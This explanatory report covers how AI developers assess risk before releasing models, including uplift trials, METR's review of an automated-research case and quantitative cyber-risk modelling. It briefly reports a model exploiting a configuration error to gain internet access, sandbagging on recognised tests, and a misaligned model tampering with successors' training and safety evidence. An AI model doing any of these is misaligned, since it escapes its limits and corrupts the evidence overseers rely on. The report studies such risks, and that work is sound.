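# Risk assessment for AI release decisions: methods, evidence and limits

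## The release decision and the evidence behind it

When an AI company finishes training a new model, it has to decide who may use it, which people in the field call the release decision or the go/no-go decision. For most software this is a commercial decision, but for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, it also affects public safety. The abilities that make such a model worth paying for can help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a pathogen, and the model may also act in ways its developer did not intend. Developers therefore test the model before release, estimate what harm it could lead to, check whether its safeguards work, and explain their reasons for releasing it. This work is called risk assessment, and much of its vocabulary comes from older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

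### The options, and which of them a developer can undo

"Go/no-go" suggests a switch with two positions. In practice there are at least five outcomes, and most of them come with conditions.

The developer can decide not to release the model, often for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In other cases, the developer only delays the release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has postponed some releases, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because the models did not yet meet its safety standards. The safety committee of OpenAI's board has also formally requested a delay twice, according to its chair Zico Kolter's testimony in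 the Musk v. Altman trial, as reported by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

A second possibility is internal deployment, in which only the company's own staff and systems use the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such model, called Model 2, which it had no plans to offer outside the company. Staff used it heavily for coding, for agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own) and for generating data. One risk of internal use, described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found far less public information about how companies decide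 on internal deployment than about how they decide on external releases, and cites researchers who suspect that formal controls may be largely absent. OpenAI has since described some of its own controls.

The next wider stage of release is access for vetted users. Anthropic (2026) describes a scheme in which it assesses a prospective partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. It may then relax some of its standard protections for that partner, relying on the vetting in their place. For example, a vaccine laboratory might get answers about dangerous viruses that an ordinary subscriber would not.

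In a general release with safeguards, the model runs on the developer's servers and anyone may send it requests, subject to measures that lower the risk. Most people know this as a chatbot or a paid programming interface. Anthropic's published plans list controls on who gets access, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers in real time), slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

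When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. Filters on the developer's servers have no effect on these copies. Restraints that the developer trained into the model remain in the copies, but they are weaker than they look. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge and report that adversarial users can easily bring the knowledge back by prompting or further training.

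Release options differ in how much a developer can reverse later. Hosted access is the easiest to reverse, because the company can tighten a filter overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. Vetted access works the same way, with fewer people to cut off. Nobody can recall open weights, because copies stay on other people's machines. Internal use is only partly reversible. If a model has spent months writing a company's code and generating its training data, switching it off leaves the code and data in place, along with whatever later models learned from them. Under any of these options, withdrawing the model cannot undo an attack or erase instructions that a user has already copied.

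The order of the steps therefore matters, since a narrow release can be widened later but publishing the weights rules out every narrower option for that model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and EconoTimes reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before staff get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before the public gets it, the company runs further tests, examines the alerts that internal use set off, and has outside parties test its most capable models. One model thus goes through several go/no-go decisions, each of which can result in conditional approval or a request for more evidence.

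### Risk, and the loop for reducing it

ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk more narrowly as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues base the overall structure of their review on ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 on content, because its narrower definition better suits the aim of protecting people from the harms of frontier AI.

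The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a million both come to one expected death. Few people would treat the two risks alike, and the evidence for them differs even more. An analyst can check the one-in-ten figure by watching a few dozen cases. If the one-in-a-million figure should have been one in ten thousand, the expected toll is a hundred deaths instead of one, but nobody can observe enough cases to find the mistake.

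Risk standards arrange the work as a sequence of stages. The details vary, but the main stages are much the same across standards. One threat is enough to show how they fit together: someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make a known biological weapon.

1. In planning, the developer settles what system it is assessing, who will use it and for what, and how much risk it will accept.
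2. Risk identification produces the threat itself: the source of danger, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. A described route of this kind, from a model's abilities to a specific serious harm, is a threat model.
3. Risk analysis attaches likelihood and severity to the route. How many people would try, how much would the model help them, and how many would die if one succeeded?
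4. Risk evaluation compares the answer with the limit from the planning stage.
5. If the risk is above the limit, mitigation follows. The developer might add a classifier that blocks questions about growing pathogens, or restrict who can ask them.

After mitigation, the developer analyses the risk again, because the safeguards may work less well than their designers hoped. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk. The developer repeats mitigation and analysis until the residual risk is acceptable, and only then releases the model. A developer that cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level has to halt the release or, if the model is already in use, recall it.

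Guide 51 also ranks the remedies. Designing the hazard out comes first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings or instructions, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For an AI model, designing the hazard out would mean something like leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It also has to happen before training, so by the time of the release decision the remaining choices are mostly guards, and somebody has to measure how strong they are.

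### What goes into the decision

The loop needs three kinds of evidence. The first is predictions of how likely and how severe the harm would be, based on tests of what the model can do and estimates of who would misuse it. The second is tests of how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent when people are actively trying to get around them. The third is a list of the threats, uses and conditions that nobody has yet examined, which helps the developer judge how far to trust the other evidence.

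The right release option depends on the combination of evidence. General release may be reasonable when the predicted harm is high but the safeguards have held up under serious attack. If the safeguards are weak but the model would be very useful to a few identifiable people, access for vetted users makes more sense. If the predicted harm is low but many conditions remain untested, there is reason to test further. This last case is the easiest to get wrong, because a table of results can look reassuring simply because nobody tested for a danger.

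Anthropic requires its own assessments to cover most of these points. Its assessors must document how they chose the threats, what the tests showed about the model, which mitigations are in place and how well they work. They must then state the remaining absolute risk and explain why they believe the benefits justify it. The process addresses gaps mainly through a review of the draft, in which colleagues look for weak methods and areas that need more evidence.

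### How safety policies came to govern release

Companies began to write rules for release decisions in 2023. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the policy matched protections to levels of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, as it noted in an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies at the Seoul summit of May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability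 that trigger stronger protections, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical. Under it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Under rules like these, a test result could, at least on paper, stop a release. But only seven of the twelve policies dealt with elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and without it a model can score below a threshold it is able to cross.

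In 2026, Anthropic weakened the link between test results and release decisions. On 10 February it reported that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold with a new version, which it said drew on more than two years' experience (Anthropic, 2026). Its main argument for the change was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also concedes that it cannot specify far in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a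 threshold.

Anthropic now relies heavily on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which weigh the remaining dangers against the benefits. This leaves more room for judgement than a fixed threshold did, but a threshold is of little use once tests can no longer show whether a model has crossed it. The reports do not accompany each release, although the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls for written arguments at an earlier stage, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. These company policies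 have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Deciding before the evidence exists

The harms that matter most are rare, severe and mostly unprecedented, and the developer must decide whether to release a model before most of the relevant experience exists. This difficulty affects all these procedures, and better documentation cannot remove it. Aviation engineers can draw on a long record of flights and accidents, but there is no comparable record of pandemics started with a chatbot's help. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

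Tests fill part of the gap, but they stop measuring improvement once models reach the top scores. When METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6, the model had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests. The conclusion that it could not easily do the work of entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. They knew the model well, but their answers are weak evidence for a claim that risk is very low. Six months later Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier ones, again because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In the same report it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents, evidence that was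 not available when it made the earlier estimate.

One response is to gather experience gradually by letting staff use a model before customers do, but some risks now arise before that step. The UK government's AI Security Institute judges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after its monitors detected a model still at the research stage exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

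## Testing what a model can do

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, so developers test something smaller and safer and infer the danger from the result. That inference takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make a dangerous model look harmless or a harmless one look dangerous.

### From a threat to a threshold

Testing starts from a threat model, and a developer has to choose which threats to test for. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it can trace a plausible route to the harm, measure the relevant ability, and show that existing tools do not already make the harm possible. The harm must also be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. One drawback of requiring a measurable ability is that a danger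 nobody yet knows how to measure goes onto a list for further research and gets no threshold.

The developer then looks for the bottleneck, the step at which most would-be attackers fail. Producing a virus from its published genetic sequence takes many steps, and help with the bottleneck could matter far more than help with easy steps, which the attacker would have managed anyway. The developer builds a proxy task for the bottleneck, a harmless stand-in such as a set of questions about failed experiments, a plan on paper, or the same laboratory procedure with a virus that does not cause disease.

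Next the testers elicit the model's best performance on the proxy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in May 2025 and since replaced, required testers to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from the model. Testers also had to test versions without safety training, because a refusal can hide an ability, and consider what an attacker might gain from extra software tools, further training and expert prompting.

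The last step is to compare the result with a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy set the biological threshold at the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it. OpenAI's "High" threshold is similar. Neither definition contains a number, so the developer must decide, largely by expert judgement, what score on the proxy corresponds to "significant help".

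"Help" also needs a baseline. OpenAI counts help beyond what tools from 2021 could give, and Anthropic's 2025 tests used tools from 2023 as the baseline. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, instead of with a fixed baseline, a long series of small improvements could take models past the threshold without any single model seeming to add much.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

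The system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical document released with the model in May 2025, divides Anthropic's tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. Most are rule-out tests, which are based on the assumption that a model that fails at an easier task will also fail at the real one. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because the real task contains difficulties that the test leaves out. A rule-in test has to show that the model reliably does something close to the dangerous task. This usually requires a trial with human participants, which costs far more and takes longer.

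A model can do too well on a test for its developer to rule out a dangerous capability, even though no one has shown that it has one. Anthropic ran two sets of long virology tasks on which a score below 50% would rule out that a model had reached the threshold, a score above 80% would indicate that it had, and anything between called for more evaluation. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range. Anthropic still concluded from other evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

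When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it, so it released Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. This rule is cautious, but as models improve, it becomes harder to show that each new one is below the threshold, and the developer has to spend more on protections that may not be necessary.

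### Question sets, agent tasks and experts

The easiest evidence to gather comes from questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers problems in virology experiments, often with a photograph or other image. In the version Anthropic used, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong one. Human experts averaged 22.1%. A developer can run a test like this on every version of a model in an afternoon. But experts wrote the questions in the language they use themselves, so a high score doesn't show that the model would help a novice, who may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

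Agent tasks take more work to build. The model gets software tools and must complete a long piece of work, such as designing the DNA sequences for a virus and writing the laboratory protocol. The virology scores above come from tasks of this kind and count the model's best result from five attempts. This scoring suits a threat model in which an attacker can try again and can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

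In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. For Opus 4, staff of the consultancy Deloitte with long biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days. Anthropic asked them for a written judgement and set no pass mark. They reported that the model substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many actors. Such evidence can show where on the route the model helps, which a single score cannot, but it depends on the judgement of a few people who already know the subject.

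None of these methods measures what a model adds for someone who lacks the expertise. Anthropic argues that measuring this requires a test that involves real people and compares the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. An uplift trial does this by giving one group the internet and another group both the internet and the model. Such trials are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven leading developers, with having run one.

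### A trial of planning

The Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

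The control group averaged 25% (±13 points), participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), and those with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). Uplift, the ratio of a group's average score to the control group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out significant additional risk.

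Arithmetic supports that caution. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 result would have been exactly 2.8, and in groups this small one or two weak plans could shift the average by that much. The ratio also could not have reached the upper line, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect scores from every participant with the model would have made it only 4. The trial therefore could not have shown the model to be dangerous by that measure, however much the model helped.

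Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where attackers also need materials, persistence and practical skill.

Larger studies of computer-based tasks have since found bigger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With access to several leading models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets that had expert scores, novices with model access also outscored experts who had only the internet.

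### A trial at the laboratory bench

The most realistic public trial gave a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, funded the experiment but had no authority over its design. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned each of them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

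Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was to keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble two rings of DNA called plasmids, and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together, these steps resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

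Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

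The trial was too small for such a hard task. It was planned around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

Other measurements from the same trial point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that pools all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate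 deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they built the model after seeing the results, but it is the better guide to the likely size of the effect.

Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. One was a pilot in which staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory put a piece of DNA into bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the pilot, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. A METR post (2026) by one of the Active Site researchers concludes that in-depth studies therefore often do not fit commercial release cycles. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the planning-trial result for Opus 4 in its table of biological evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, because the company had not repeated the trial with the newer model.

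### Why a plan and an experiment can disagree

Part of the gap comes from scoring. Written plans are given partial credit, so a plan with a fatal mistake can still score 63%. In the lab, one wrong DNA fragment means no virus and a score of zero. Two trials could report very different uplift even if the model gave the same help in both.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing a thing or watching someone else do it. The wet-lab trial provides some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But more than half of the control group mastered cell culture with no teacher, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

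SecureBio and the research institute RAND later reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests a simpler explanation (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). For example, the models recommended the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong method for joining them, whereas models from 2026 recommended the right fragments and method.

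The difference between these explanations matters for a release decision. Better text from a newer model would help novices only a little if they failed for lack of practice, but if they failed because the advice was wrong, that barrier has been falling since the trial ended. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial can't show how much each explanation contributed. It seems unwise to treat a null result from mid-2025 as reassurance about late-2026 models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case.

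### Why a test score is a lower bound

A capability test shows that a model can do at least what the testers got it to do with their prompts, tools and effort, but it can't rule out that someone will later get more out of the model. If the testers got less than the model was capable of, the result is called under-elicited, and you can't tell this from the score alone.

Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with those models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. Using the models more did not predict success either.

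Developers can also fail to draw out a model's full ability. For one set of its virology tasks, Anthropic tested versions of its models without safety training, expecting that fewer refusals would bring out more ability. The finished models, which had safety training, scored higher. If Anthropic had tested only the versions without it, it would have underestimated the abilities of the models it was about to release.

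The gap can widen after release, as users share better prompts and build software around the model, and a thief who obtained the weights could train it further. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, testers therefore had to leave a margin below the threshold and informally forecast how far results might rise before the next round of tests. A new round was due after six months' worth of such improvements, or once a model had advanced by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computing power. The policy described these future gains as very difficult to estimate.

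Most users, like the novices, will get worse results than the developer's test. But when a single success could be a catastrophe, the most skilled person who might try matters more than the average one. A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognises a test. If that happens, OpenAI plans either to find a way to overcome it or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability.

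### When the tests run out

A test saturates when models score too high on it for the results to distinguish between them. The Virology Capabilities Test saturated early. Anthropic had set its threshold at the human experts' average, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed before Opus 4 existed. METR notes that another model of the time, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

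Saturation is most damaging to rule-out tests, which provide evidence of safety only while models fail them. Passing removes that evidence but doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Harder questions help for a while. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to estimate how well each task separates stronger from weaker models. Many tasks no longer separated them, but a group of difficult ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in that group, whose tasks in theory matter most for real-world risk.

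The problem is more acute in AI research, because models have improved fastest at the work that is easiest to test. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists its evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems. It scored 0.613 on an internal suite of research tasks, whose designer had judged that any score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

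### METR's review of the automated-research case

Without its main rule-out test, Anthropic relied on its survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic reported that no participant thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. The company concluded from this and the other evidence that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

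METR began an official review in March 2026, with access to some unpublished material, and released it in May as *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Its central criticism is that the evidence does not establish the conclusion. The most serious flaw in the survey was its answer scale. The lowest option for the key question was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as someone who thought there was no chance.

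METR also doubted that the respondents could judge the matter well, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since its title named the threshold and the table with the key question asked about abilities that "we" did not expect to see. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer above the lowest option, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

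Two objections apply to the argument as a whole. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for research in every dangerous field. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument. Second, the report considered only full automation. If models carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers. In the survey, the staff's median estimate was that the model had doubled productivity, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

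METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by several months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. The public use came after the release, so it could not have informed the release decision.

METR's correspondence with Anthropic led to two versions of the review. The original, which addresses the report as first published, contains one further significant criticism, that the report counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five respondents never directly answered the key question and "was clearly answering something different". METR dropped this point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also dropped a minor complaint that the report had left out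 the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the question. The other criticisms stand in both versions, and METR gave no issue its most severe rating. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

METR recommended that future surveys have more respondents, use neutral wording, and either offer an option for a chance below 1% or let respondents enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that might change before full automation, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power. By August 2026, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, though it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast.

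## Predicting harm with risk models

A risk model is meant to estimate how much harm an AI model would cause. The analyst splits a threat model into steps, gives each step a frequency, a probability or a loss, and combines them into an estimate of harm. A developer can't get this estimate from a test score alone. If its model scored 83% on a set of virology tasks, the number of attacks to expect and the damage they would do also depend on how many people want to cause the harm, what stops them at present, and which of those obstacles the model removes.

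### The basic calculation

For misuse, the simplest risk model multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × chance that each attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals are able to try a certain kind of attack, and each successful attack costs its victims $10 million.

| | Without the model | With the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
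| Actors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who attempt | 20% | 30% |
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% |
| Successes a year | 2 | 9 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $90 million |

Without safeguards, the model adds seven successful attacks a year, or $70 million in harm. This is its marginal risk, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened anyway.

Of the seven additional successes, one comes from the extra attempts alone, since 300 attempts at the old 1% success rate would produce three successes instead of two. The higher success rate alone would add four, since 200 attempts at 3% would produce six. The other two arise because the 100 extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. An uplift trial can help estimate the success rate, but not how many more people would try.

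### Fault trees and event trees

The method comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from the accident, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what could happen next, branching at each safety system depending on whether it works.

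Risk models mostly combine probabilities in two ways. If an attack requires several steps, its chance of success is the product of their probabilities, so three steps with a 50% chance each give 12.5%. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance of success is one minus the chance that all of them fail. Routes with a 30% and a 20% chance therefore give 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. Blocking the 30% route still leaves the attacker a 20% chance, but blocking a step that both routes share stops the attack.

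Reactor engineers can list most of the ways their system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of general-purpose AI, because people use it in open-ended settings and it can fail in ways that hide the error.

### A model of one kind of attack

The research organisation SaferAI has adapted the method to AI in two papers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. The analyst chooses representative scenarios, splits each into parts, estimates the risk without AI, picks tests relevant to those parts, asks experts how a given test result would change the estimates for those parts, and combines the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack.

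Choosing the scenarios involves a lot of judgement. Standard lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations. The team dropped implausible ones and favoured those with a historical record or in which AI seemed likely to matter. The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur redirecting company invoices to a state agency stealing missile designs.

In one of the nine models, for example, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its website, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom. To estimate how many such gangs exist, the team started from 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with software rented from a ransomware operator. The team assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs target companies that size, that 40% of those both steal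 and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs.

Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. The cyber paper estimates the chance of success by splitting the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. It assigns a 65% chance to moving through the company's network, for example, and 80% to the final encryption. Multiplying the chances for all the tactics gives a 6.4% chance of technical success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, averaged over those who pay and those who refuse, $165,000 in ransom. The baseline is therefore roughly 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

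The team checked only the model's baseline against real-world data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, which is reassuringly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The comparison can't show whether the model correctly predicts the effect of AI.

### Why analysts simulate

None of these inputs is known exactly. The team put the number of gangs at 1 to 40, the attempts per gang at 75 to 500, and the cost of an attack at $350,000 to $1.9 million. The estimated yearly harm is under $2 million with all the low values and about $2.4 billion with all the high ones. Both extremes are unlikely because each requires several unlikely values at once.

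A Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely the values in between are. The analyst turns each range into a probability curve. A computer then draws one value from each curve, multiplies the values together and records the result, repeating this many thousands of times. In the cyber paper, each round takes all its values from a single expert, so one expert's optimism about gangs is not combined with another's pessimism about losses. The results form a distribution, from which a developer can calculate the average harm or the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

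The distribution also corrects the underestimate that can result from multiplying only the most likely values. Most of these ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it, so the average is higher than the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team used a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the lowest value is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 40, the average is 13.5 gangs. Doing the same for attempts and losses raises the estimate from $102 million to about $182 million without changing any of the inputs.

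### From a test score to a change in risk

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each number. The cyber paper uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws in published software. For each factor in the risk model, experts considered a series of test tasks of increasing difficulty. They assumed that a given task was the hardest one an AI could reliably solve and estimated, for example, how likely a gang with full access to that AI would be to get past a particular defence. Their estimates form a curve relating test scores to risk, which an analyst can reuse when a new AI model comes out. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this with one benchmark and one factor.

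The benchmarks are sometimes only loosely related to the risk factors they are used to predict. For example, the team used Cybench to predict the size of ransoms because it contains cryptography puzzles, but conceded that ransoms probably have little to do with either of the two benchmarks it used.

The team also had to improvise to place a real model on the curve. In the best BountyBench result they knew of, an OpenAI model solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113, then counted tasks from the easiest up until adding another rank would have exceeded 113. This credited the model with the 14 easiest tasks, 12 of which it had not solved, and with none of the three harder tasks it had solved.

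### Asking experts

Nobody has data linking a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the curve depends on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Working alone, each expert first gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. Letting experts set their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then see each other's answers, discuss their reasons with a facilitator and submit final estimates, which the analysts combine.

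Discussion among experts can raise considerations that no test covers. For the ransomware model, some experts thought that AI would lead to many new gangs. Others replied that the main barrier to entry is gaining operators' trust, not technical skill, and that LockBit, a well-known operator, required affiliates to deposit one bitcoin.

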